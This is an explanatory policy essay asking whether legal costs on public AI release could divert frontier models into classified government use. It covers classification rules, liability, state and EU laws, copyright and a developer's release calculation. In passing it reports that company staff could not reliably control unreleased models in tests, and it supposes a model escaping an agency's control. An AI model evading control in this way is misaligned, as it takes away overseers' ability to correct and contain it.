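# Could legal pressure on public AI push the most capable models into classified government use?

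## What a classified setting is and how frontier models are overseen now

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. In the United States, private companies build these models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and most people use them through an app or a paid connection over the internet. The companies also sell to the government, and some of their models run in classified settings, which are networks, facilities or programmes open only to people with a security clearance and a need to know. By 2026, California, the European Union and the US federal government all had rules or procedures related to the release of such models. Some people had also begun to worry that if the law makes it expensive to offer a powerful model to the public, the developer may stop doing so, and the model may end up in secret government use, where nobody outside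 can examine it.

### The claim in four links

The worry is a chain of four claims.

1. Law makes public release costly, through lawsuits, reporting duties, tests or delay.
2. The developer responds by holding the model back.
3. The model goes to the government, instead of sitting unused or staying inside the company.
4. People outside then lose sight of it.

Any one of these links can fail while the others hold, so all four are less likely to hold together than any one alone. As an illustration, if each link had a 70 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, the chance of all four holding would be about 24 per cent (0.7⁴).

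*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 blog post from AI Futures Notes, argues that some safety policies could delay the public release of frontier models without restricting their use inside companies. Several safety measures take effect only at public release. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a transparency report before they release a frontier model, covering catastrophic risks, evaluations and the role of outside evaluators. Proposed liability rules would give companies a stronger reason to delay release, because a company would pay when its model did substantial harm, and a model that only its own staff use does little direct harm to anyone. The post is about the widening gap between the AI that companies have and the AI that the public has, not a move onto classified networks, and its author is "far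 from confident" that the policies do more harm than good.

Developers, however, have a financial incentive to release their models widely. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who has joined OpenAI, argues in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog that developers depend on the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. The data centres now under construction are planned for customers worldwide, and Ball thinks nobody spends $100 billion on one to serve a hundred companies on a government list. He was writing about government restrictions, but the same reasoning applies whatever causes the delay, so legal costs would have to be very large before withholding a model became cheaper than releasing it.

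Developers also hold models back for reasons other than legal exposure. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Staff at both companies could not reliably control the models in tests, so they were debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use. The account does not mention legal exposure. The fact that a model is unreleased is therefore not by itself evidence that the law kept it off the market.

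A model that stays off the market does not necessarily reach the government. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank close to the Trump administration, complains that such models can escape the government's view. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before other trusted partners (organisations that get a model ahead of its general release) receive it. The arrangement covers models that a company plans to release, so a model that a company keeps to itself falls outside it, or at best under an ambiguous clause about models "under development". The institute adds that the government has no view into Safe Superintelligence, a developer that has never released anything. Its proposed remedies range from monthly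 reports to compulsory government access. If Washington made access compulsory, the government would routinely receive held-back models, whether or not public release had become more expensive.

Other writers expect the government to take the best models for reasons of its own. *Dawn of the “national security” tier of AI*, a forum post, predicts that any AI above a certain level of general intelligence will be reserved for national security, because no state will tolerate private companies with more hacking power than its own agencies. Ball spends much of a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, arguing against a government monopoly on frontier AI. Both describe roughly the outcome that the four-link chain predicts, but in their accounts state power drives it, and repealing every liability rule and transparency law would not change that power.

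### How classification works

Classification is a legal status that an official gives to information. *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (2009), signed by President Barack Obama, sets the rules. The Information Security Oversight Office, a unit of the National Archives, publishes the order and monitors compliance with it. The order was still in force when the office sent the president its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025). It defines three levels by the damage that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

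An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. The information must fall into one of eight categories, including intelligence methods, cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do.

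The condition about ownership and control matters most here. On a plain reading, an official cannot classify a company's privately built model merely because it is powerful. Officials can classify a version that the company builds for an agency, the agency's test results, and the record of what its analysts asked the model to do, even while the company keeps selling the underlying model to the public.

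Nuclear weapons information is an exception because the Atomic Energy Act can make it secret even when a private person worked it out from public sources. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public material in 1976, and the government then classified his work. The paper suggests that models become more likely to cross the same legal threshold as they approach the ability of a physics student. This would allow secrecy without government ownership, though only for nuclear weapons information.

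The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or administrative error, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. If they cannot settle on an earlier date for declassification, the default term is ten years, though they may set it as long as 25 and in some cases extend it. Even ten years is very long for AI, because Ball counts a model's time at the frontier in months. There is reason to doubt how well agencies follow the rules. In the 2024 fiscal year, the Information Security Oversight Office examined nine of the guides that tell staff what to classify, from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the military research agency DARPA. It found faults in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the guide's user.

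To see classified information, a person needs a favourable eligibility decision (usually called a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. An agency starts the clearance process, investigators look into the person's background, officials judge the results, and vetting continues afterwards. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that one defence agency does about 95 per cent of background investigations and that much of the data reported to Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances take. An outside testing group that wanted cleared staff therefore could not rely on the official waiting times. The latest official count in ClearanceJobs' *How many people have a top secret security clearance* (2022) is from 2019, when 4.2 million people were eligible for some level of access and 1.3 million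 of them held Top Secret clearances.

Very few of those people can see any given secret, because access also requires a need to know. According to a government briefing text posted by The Black Vault, an archive of released documents, whoever holds the information decides whether to share it and must first confirm the requester's identity, clearance and official reason for asking. An AI researcher with a Top Secret clearance and a strong interest in model safety can't examine a model on a Top Secret network unless someone inside decides that her duties require it.

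Special access programmes restrict access further. Under Executive Order 13526, only a few senior officials, such as the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, can normally create one. They can do so only if a statute requires it or if they find that the threat to the information is exceptional and the ordinary rules cannot protect it. The number of people with access must be "reasonably small". Even at the Information Security Oversight Office, access may be limited to the director and one colleague, or to the director alone.

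### Four conditions of a model

A frontier model can be public, limited to selected users, internal-only or classified. Anyone, or nearly anyone, can use a public model, usually as a paying customer. Sometimes the developer also publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run it.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defence think tank, traces the practice of releasing models to selected users to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with partners first. In 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to organisations it had chosen, to find and fix flaws in their own software. It then offered the public a version with added safeguards under the name Fable 5, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) recounts. A closed government channel is an arrangement in which a government limits a capability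 to itself and users it selects, and it need not involve classified information. For example, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that for a few days in June 2026 Washington allowed Mythos 5 back into use on restricted terms, after an export control had led Anthropic to withdraw it.

Almost every model goes through a period of internal-only use. While a company tests a new model, trains it to refuse harmful requests and works out how to run it cheaply, its engineers use it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says this stage lasts months and argues that the public, policymakers and outside auditors cannot see the model's dangers during that time. OpenAI announced its o3 model four months before releasing it. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the models inside the top companies were about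 two months ahead of the public ones. That estimate may already be too low, given what Mills heard in November.

In July 2025, Anthropic became the first frontier developer authorised to deploy its models on classified US networks, according to Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute. Claude remained on sale to the public. A model can be in classified and public use at once, and the classified copy takes nothing away from the public as long as the public copy is as good. The claim examined here requires a model in classified use that has no public equal but would have had one if the legal burden of release had been lighter.

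### What outsiders can check about a public model

How much the public would lose if the most capable models moved into classified use depends on how much it can see now. Customers supply most of the scrutiny by using a model for purposes its developer never thought of and complaining when it goes wrong. AI Futures Notes says that full public release is valuable for learning what a model can do, and that release to a small group of partners loses most of that benefit.

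Independent organisations also run external evaluations, which test a model or review a developer's safety claims, though RUSI notes that nobody has settled how much access this work requires. Developers also publish information themselves, some of it required by SB 53 and, from the start of 2027, by New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state of California. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their models' capabilities and reduce systemic risks, but according to Just Security, a law and policy journal, it is vague about how much reduction is enough. Lawsuits are slower and less predictable, but a court can order a company to hand over internal documents that no regulator has asked for.

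Part of the oversight of public models is already secret. The National Security Agency and other bodies use classified tests to decide which models exceed a set threshold of cyber capability and so count as covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409. RUSI contrasts this with the EU, whose AI Office can also demand access to a model, but under a published statute. Semafor reports that the White House does not plan to release the details of its testing framework. People can therefore use a public model without knowing what the government tested it for or what the tests found.

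### Five questions for the historical cases

Frontier AI's record is too short to show whether legal pressure pushes capability into secrecy. Longer records exist for cryptography, satellite imaging, and private inventions under secrecy orders, which stop a patent from being issued and forbid the applicant to disclose the invention. Asking the same five questions about each case allows us to compare them with AI and with each other.

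1. Who had the capability first? If the government built it, nothing migrated from public to secret use, and the case says little about private developers who change course.
2. What made it secret? An order, a contract, a funding decision and a company's own choice are different mechanisms, and a reform that removes one may leave the rest in place.
3. How long did the secret lead last? Two months and twenty years call for different responses.
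4. Who outside could check it while it was secret? Congress, courts, cleared contractors and foreign competitors are all possible answers, and so is nobody.
5. Was legal cost on public use the cause? It is easy to find capabilities that were both secret and legally risky to sell. To support the claim, a case has to show someone who would have gone public and who turned to the government because the law had made the public route too expensive.

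## Which legal costs a public release carries and a classified use avoids

A legal cost can push a model into classified government use only if it applies to public release and not to classified use. If a company can also avoid the cost by keeping the model for its own staff, it has a reason to withhold the model from the public but no particular reason to give it to an agency. A company that sells the same model to the public and to an agency still bears the cost of public release, so it saves nothing until it ends that release.

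### Lawsuits over harm

Statutes usually cap their fines, but damages in a lawsuit often have no fixed limit. In the United States, people who blame a chatbot for an injury sue mainly under state law. They can claim negligence, meaning the company failed to take reasonable care, or product liability, meaning the product had a defective design or lacked adequate warnings.

The first prominent case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of the Character.AI chatbot in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including product liability, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. In *Raine v. OpenAI*,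 filed in a California court in August 2025, two parents blame ChatGPT for the suicide of their 16-year-old son. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the product. Seven more suits against the company followed in November 2025, and none of the eight had reached trial by the start of 2026.

A developer can't protect itself just by doing what its competitors do. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not fitting a working radio, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. They argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards body NIST, may therefore already carry weight in court. They note that the EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. Its revised Product Liability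 Directive, which counts software as a product, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

All these cases start with an injury. A public release makes an injury more likely because it puts a model in front of millions of strangers, some of them children or people in distress. The users of a classified network are adults with clearances, so most of the suits developers now face could not arise there. Most could not arise from internal-only use either, so fear of them gives a company no reason to prefer supplying an agency over keeping the model for its own engineers.

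Classified use can still hurt people. A soldier might act on bad advice from a model, or an analyst might use one to put an innocent person on a watch list. A victim who sued would face obstacles that a consumer suing over a public model does not, including the state secrets privilege, which can keep evidence out of court.

### The government contractor defence

The developer might also have a defence of its own. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia, and David Boyle, its co-pilot, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch opened outward and water pressure had held it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

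1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that choosing a design for military equipment means trading off safety against effectiveness, and that federal law leaves that decision to officials. It also reasoned that contractors would raise their prices or refuse the work if juries could punish them for those choices.

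The defence is a very poor fit for a commercial model sold unchanged. The Court gave the example of a procurement officer who orders stock helicopters by model number. If their hatches happen to open outward, the government has no real interest in that feature, because no official chose it. The federal appeals court for the western states took the same view in a group of asbestos cases from Hawaii in 1992, when it refused the defence to companies that had sold the military much the same insulation they sold to everyone else. An agency that buys access to a standard frontier model is in a similar position to the officer ordering stock helicopters.

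The developer may have a stronger defence when it builds a version for the agency. Suppose an agency asks for a model that refuses fewer requests, then reviews and approves the training plan. If the model causes harm by answering a request that the commercial version would have refused, the developer can say that the government made that choice. It would have a weaker case if the harm came from a confident false statement of the kind the commercial version also makes, since no official asked for that. Courts would also have to decide what counts as a reasonably precise specification for a model. Nobody can specify billions of weights individually, so the specification would have to describe behaviour, and a developer cannot guarantee how a model will behave in every situation.

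The duty to warn gives a developer a reason to tell the government about known faults, though no reason to tell anyone else.

Where *Boyle* does not help, a developer can ask for an indemnity, a promise that the government will cover its losses. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets agencies authorised by the president grant one when it would help the national defence. Under the procurement rules, the contract must involve risks that are "unusually hazardous or nuclear", a senior official must approve, and the government pays only for losses beyond the contractor's insurance. In 1998 the Army granted such an indemnity to the maker of the anthrax vaccine it was giving to soldiers. An official might well consider a model that can plan cyberattacks unusually hazardous, but would find it harder to justify that description for a model that summarises reports. The indemnity would cover work under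 the contract, but not suits over a public copy of the model.

Both protections require a government contract but not secrecy. Congress can also protect products that the public uses. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, makers of approved anti-terrorism products are presumed to qualify for the contractor defence in lawsuits over a terrorist attack, even if they sold the product to private customers. Kierans and colleagues describe an older example, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear power industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. A similar cap for AI would weaken the incentive to withhold models, but it would leave some victims of a very large accident without full compensation.

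### State transparency laws

California's SB 53 imposes duties on developers before they release a model. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers a developer once it has started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large developer must then publish a safety framework that covers internal use as well as release. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The only duty that starts when the developer deploys a model is the transparency report. The penalty for a large developer is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

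This California law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. On a plain reading, a federal agency is a third party, so a developer that built a new frontier model and delivered it only to the Department of Defense would have to publish a transparency report. It would not have to publish one for a model that it lent to the government mainly for evaluation, because the definition excludes that.

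Three other provisions narrow this duty. A developer may redact what it must to protect national security, but it has to describe and justify the redactions as far as security allows and keep the full text for five years. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", so the developer need not assess what an agency might lawfully do with the model. The Act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so an agency could remove the duty to publish the report by writing a secrecy clause into the contract, without any new federal statute.

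The exclusion for lawful federal activity has limits. If a model escaped an agency's control during lawful use, a lawyer could argue that the danger came from the model, not from the agency's activity. One kind of reportable incident, a loss of control that causes death or injury, does not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, so California could still require a report unless the contract forbade it.

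Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call the internal-use provisions of New York's RAISE Act nearly identical to California's, with quarterly summaries to the regulator and public reports tied to external release. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew every two years. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that moved all its work onto classified contracts would still have to register if it did any of that work in New York, unless federal law overrode the requirement.

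Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The requirement applies to the company, so withholding one model from the public would not end it. But an auditor without a security clearance could not inspect a classified copy and would have to rely on what the company was free to say about it.

Kwon and Casper doubt that the internal-use duties achieve much. Neither California nor New York defines the "extensive" internal use that requires a review. Regulators receive summaries without the underlying data and cannot check them. If they are right, a model used only internally already gets little effective scrutiny, so a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny does not need a classified contract.

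### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to Kierans and colleagues, the Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, far more than the state penalties.

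The EU AI Act's requirements apply mainly when a company places a model on the EU market. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models used only internally. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls this an open question, while Kwon and Casper argue that the Act would usually cover them. A company that uses its own model generally builds it into a system with tools and data, and a recital (an explanatory passage before the Act's articles) treats a model as placed on the market when its provider puts such a system into service. But the same recital weakens their argument by exempting purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used a model to design its next product might or might not qualify for this exemption. Kwon and Casper note that even if the Act applies,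 the detailed report on a model is due only when the provider markets it, and that for internal models regulators mostly see a general description of the company's safety process.

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems marketed, put into service or used, "with or without modification", exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. An unmodified commercial model used this way therefore qualifies for the exclusion, although it would not qualify for protection under *Boyle*.

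The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. The Act still governs a system that a company sells to both a defence ministry and a bank, or one built for soldiers that later goes to the police for ordinary law enforcement. The exclusion also covers AI systems without mentioning general-purpose models, so a lawyer could argue that some duties still apply when a company sells a bare model to a European ministry. An American developer that supplied only American agencies would rarely need the exclusion, since it would not have put anything on the EU market. The EU's duties come closest of any in force to what the claim describes, because they are expensive, begin mostly at release, and largely vanish in defence work. They also largely vanish, or at least become much lighter, when a company uses a model only internally.

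### Copyright

Most copyright liability arises before anyone decides whether to release a model. The developer copies text, images or code to train it, and that copying may infringe. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California held in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, a lawful exception to copyright, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. It would have owed that money even if it had never released a model trained on the books.

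Releasing a model publicly can still weaken its developer's fair use defense. Fair use depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in the same month, another California judge suggested that training a model could fail this test if the model's output flooded the market with competing works. A model used only on a classified network would not put competing works on the market. Authors would also find it hard to learn which works a developer had copied to train a secret model, though secrecy would not reduce the developer's liability.

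If the US government, or a contractor acting for it with its authorisation or consent, infringes a patent or copyright, the owner can sue only the United States under 28 U.S.C. 1498. The owner can recover "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims but cannot get an order that stops the work. In ordinary copyright cases, a court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. Under section 1498, a copyright owner can claim compensation for the loss or minimum statutory damages, normally $750 per work.

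Section 1498's protection would be valuable to a company that trained a model under an agency contract that consented to the copying. The standard procurement clause that gives such consent covers patents and does not mention copyright, so a developer would have to negotiate for it. The protection does nothing for a company that trained a commercial model at its own expense and later sold it to an agency, because the company made those copies for itself. Section 1498 therefore does little for a company that withdraws a finished model from the market.

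### What a ban would change

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would reach much further than any of these laws. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, no "person or entity" could develop or deploy superintelligent AI. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, as Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a federal charter. When the bill was unveiled, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered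 it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Keeping a model inside the company would not exempt it from Bernie Sanders' proposed "superintelligence" ban. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying, internally or externally, a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One of these is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Since the sponsors have said that existing models can automate such research, Reason argues that the bill would outlaw models now in use.

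Whether the ban would bind federal agencies depends on how the bill defines a "person". US courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, and the Supreme Court relied on that presumption in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). Unless the bill's definitions or context show otherwise, agencies could probably still build what the ban forbids others to build. The sponsors' summary uses the broader word "entity" and does not mention agencies, but it has no legal force.

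The sponsors compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which supports the same reading. The Atomic Energy Act forbids private people and companies to make or possess nuclear weapons, but the government makes them in contractor-run laboratories, and this is not generally considered a loophole.

The scope of any exemption would shape what developers did next:

- If the ban bound agencies too, a company could not escape by selling to them. It could stop, move abroad or break the law.
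- If the ban exempted agencies but not their contractors, a company could still not build the model. An agency would need its own staff and computers, and might hire the company's researchers.
- If the ban exempted agencies and their contractors, the government would become the only lawful buyer. A company with a trained model, a large staff and half-built data centres could sell to it or write the investment off.

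Existing laws let a company choose between public sales and government work, and most of their costs are small enough to pay. A company can pay a $1 million fine, for example, and keep selling to the public. A ban on public sales that exempted government contractors would remove that choice, so it would push companies into government use much more strongly than any law now in force.

### Which costs remain in classified use

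| Legal cost | What triggers it | Does it still apply in classified use? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence and product liability | An injury | Partly. Far fewer people can sue. *Boyle* may protect a version built to government specifications, and an indemnity may cover the rest. |
| SB 53 transparency report | Making the model available to a third party | Yes on a plain reading, with redactions, unless it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. |
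| SB 53 internal-use summaries | The developer's own use | Yes for the developer's own use, unless a federal contract forbids it. They do not cover lawful federal activity. |
| RAISE Act registration | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York | Yes for developers working there, unless federal law overrides it. |
| SB 315 audit, from 2028 | Being a large frontier developer | The company still needs an audit, but an uncleared auditor cannot see the classified copy. |
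| EU AI Act | Mainly, placing a model on the EU market | Largely no, if the use is exclusively for defence or national security. |
| Copyright | Copying, mostly before and during training | Yes for copies already made. Section 1498 moves the claim to the government if the company copied for it and with its consent. |
| Proposed superintelligence ban | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying | Yes for companies, unless Congress exempts contractors. Probably no for agencies. |

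### Attaching duties to capability

If duties that begin at release encourage companies to withhold models, lawmakers could instead apply those duties once a model reaches a given level of capability, whoever uses it. The company would then have to do the same testing and reporting for an internal model as for a public one, and withholding the model would avoid only the risk of lawsuits.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine what they call approval regulation, under which a developer would need a government licence before training a model, before releasing its weights and before offering access over the internet. Their precedents include the Food and Drug Administration, which follows a drug from laboratory work to the market, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires one permit to build a reactor and another licence to run it. They think such a scheme could survive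 a First Amendment challenge, but that Congress would have to pass a new statute and that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

To enforce rules on a model, a regulator would first have to know that it exists. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would require every developer of an advanced system to give the Department of Energy information about it on request, and would bar anyone who had not complied from deploying it. Kwon and Casper say that the bill has no way to enforce its duties on systems that never leave the company. The gap seems narrower in the text on congress.wiki, because the fine of at least $1 million a day applies to withholding information as well as to unlawful deployment. The department could punish a company for refusing a request, but it would not know to ask about a model that nobody outside the company had heard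 of.

Capability is also difficult to measure at the right moment. California and the EU use computing power because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to the model's capability. Tests measure capability better but come later. An internal model also keeps changing as engineers retrain it and connect it to new tools. Kwon and Casper point out that many small changes can add up to a large one without any single change crossing the reporting threshold. But a threshold that is too strict burdens ordinary research.

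A capability trigger would remove the advantage of internal-only use more easily than the advantage of classified use. States cannot regulate federal agencies, so Congress would have to place the duty on agencies and their contractors and have inspectors with clearances enforce it. Mark and Scher also discuss a companion policy that would work in the opposite direction, in which the government could classify dangerous AI research, including research done in private companies, on the model of the Atomic Energy Act. The government would then hide that research from the public regardless of the legal burdens on releasing a model.

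## What a developer gains and loses by holding a model back

A developer with a finished frontier model can compare what it would gain by releasing the model with what it would gain by holding it back. If it releases the model, it gains the added revenue minus the expected legal cost. If it holds the model back, it gains whatever the government gives for it, plus the value of using it only inside the company. Executives also weigh safety and reputation, but this comparison shows how large the legal cost would have to be to change a decision based on money.

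### The release calculation

The developer earns more by holding the model back if

G + I > R − L

where each letter stands for an amount of money over the same period, say a year.

- R is the added revenue: what customers would pay the company with the new model on sale, minus what they would pay if it sold only its older models.
- L is the expected legal cost of release: the size of each possible judgment, settlement or fine multiplied by its probability, plus the cost of compliance. A 5 per cent chance of a $20 billion judgment counts as $1 billion.
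- G is the government income that the company gets only if it withholds the model from everyone else. A company that sells one model to both banks and the army earns its army income either way, so that income does not count.
- I is the value of internal-only use. Engineers can also use a model that the company has released, so I covers only what the company gains by being the sole user.

Rearranged, holding back wins once L is larger than R − G − I.

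L, like R, is the difference between releasing the new model and withholding it. If the company withholds the new model, its older models stay on sale and people can still sue over them. If the new model treats distressed users more carefully than its predecessor did, releasing it might even lower the company's legal costs.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company's filing for its sale of shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is a rate of $68 billion a year, or about $186 million a day. Few of the legal costs and government contracts in the news are large by comparison.

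| Item | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to take in as much |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum RAISE Act fine for a first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Ceiling of a 2025 Pentagon AI contract | $200 million | 26 hours |
| Public-sector revenue Anthropic expected for 2026 | over $500 million | about 3 days |
| Copyright settlement over pirated books | $1.5 billion | 8 days |
| Maximum EU AI Act fine, at 3 per cent of turnover | about $2 billion | 11 days |

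The copyright settlement is here only for scale, since Anthropic would have owed it without releasing anything.

The $200 million figure comes from the Defense Department's AI office. In July 2025 CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, under which the department may pay each company up to that amount but may pay much less. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, used contract papers that The Intercept had sued to obtain and found that the prototypes built under these awards became the basis of AI tools on classified networks. All four companies kept selling to the public, so strictly the awards add nothing to G. They are only a rough guide to what the Pentagon pays for frontier AI. There is no newer price. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in May that eight companies had agreed to put their AI on classified networks,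 but officials did not give the contract values, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026).

Anthropic's head of public sector projected that its government business would reach multiple billions of dollars within five years, according to court filings covered in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. But this income can disappear very quickly because it depends on one customer. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Defense Department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks.

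The government could pay far more for a model that nobody else had. According to WinBuzzer, defence leaders were seeking $33.7 billion for science, technology and autonomous systems in 2026, and $5 billion would be about 15 per cent of that. But an agency that can buy the commercial model for much less has little reason to pay for exclusive use unless it wants to keep the model from others.

An official who wanted exclusive use of a model might find it cheaper to threaten the developer than to pay it. The same court filings concern the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. The company's finance chief estimated that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than 100 business customers had written to ask what the blacklisting meant for them. That loss would be many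 times larger than the defence contracts. A developer that gave in to such a threat would be protecting its commercial revenue, and lighter liability rules would not help it.

### Why only the added revenue counts

If Anthropic held back one model, most customers would keep paying for the models it already sells, so it would not lose the full $68 billion a year. Suppose a new model would add $5 billion a year and the government would pay $0.2 billion for exclusive use. Both figures are assumptions, and the second is taken from the 2025 ceiling. Leaving internal use aside, the company would then do better by withholding the model only if releasing it added more than $4.8 billion a year in legal costs. That is more than three copyright settlements every year, or 4,800 maximum fines for a first violation of the RAISE Act.

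Internal use lowers the legal cost at which the company would withhold the model. If being the sole user were worth $2 billion a year, the company would withhold it once legal costs exceeded $2.8 billion. If being the sole user were worth more than $4.8 billion, the company would withhold the model even if it had no risk of being sued.

A guess of $5 billion in lost revenue is about 7 per cent of Anthropic's current revenue. The company's quarterly revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, though nobody outside can tell how much of that came from new models. A company whose models fall behind also loses customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the share filing, attributes the third quarter's slower growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others. But businesses that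 have built a model into their daily work take time to switch. *Anthropic* (PitchBook, 2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, while switching costs last. So the revenue lost by holding a model back probably starts small and grows.

A short delay therefore costs much less than permanent withdrawal. If the added revenue shrinks in step with the lead, a three-month delay loses between 16 per cent (with a 12-month half-life) and 29 per cent (with a six-month half-life) of all the revenue the model would have added, or $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion of a $5 billion total. A legal cost far too small to keep a model off the market for good might still delay its release by a few months if waiting reduced that cost, for example because the developer could use the time to test the model and add safeguards.

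The calculation uses revenue rather than profit, which overstates the gain from release. If answering customers' requests cost half of the $5 billion, the threshold would fall to $2.3 billion. But a company that has already committed to paying for computing power owes most of that money whether or not it releases the model, so revenue is a reasonable measure in the short run.

Expected cost is also a poor guide to very large, unlikely losses. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. A board that can't insure against ruin may withhold a model even when the average loss looks bearable. But a company can't pay out more than it has. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit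 at the end of September 2026. A $300 billion judgment and a $3 trillion one would both bankrupt it, so the larger one gives its owners hardly any more reason for caution.

### What sole internal use is worth

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI testing group Apollo Research, gives two reasons why a developer might keep its best models to itself. First, a model that can do AI research would replace the company's scarcest and most expensive labour. In the paper's scenario, a company goes from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and income from selling access could soon look small by comparison. Second, if the first company to build a general human-level AI wins most of the market, a leading developer has good reason not to sell competitors a tool that would help them catch up.

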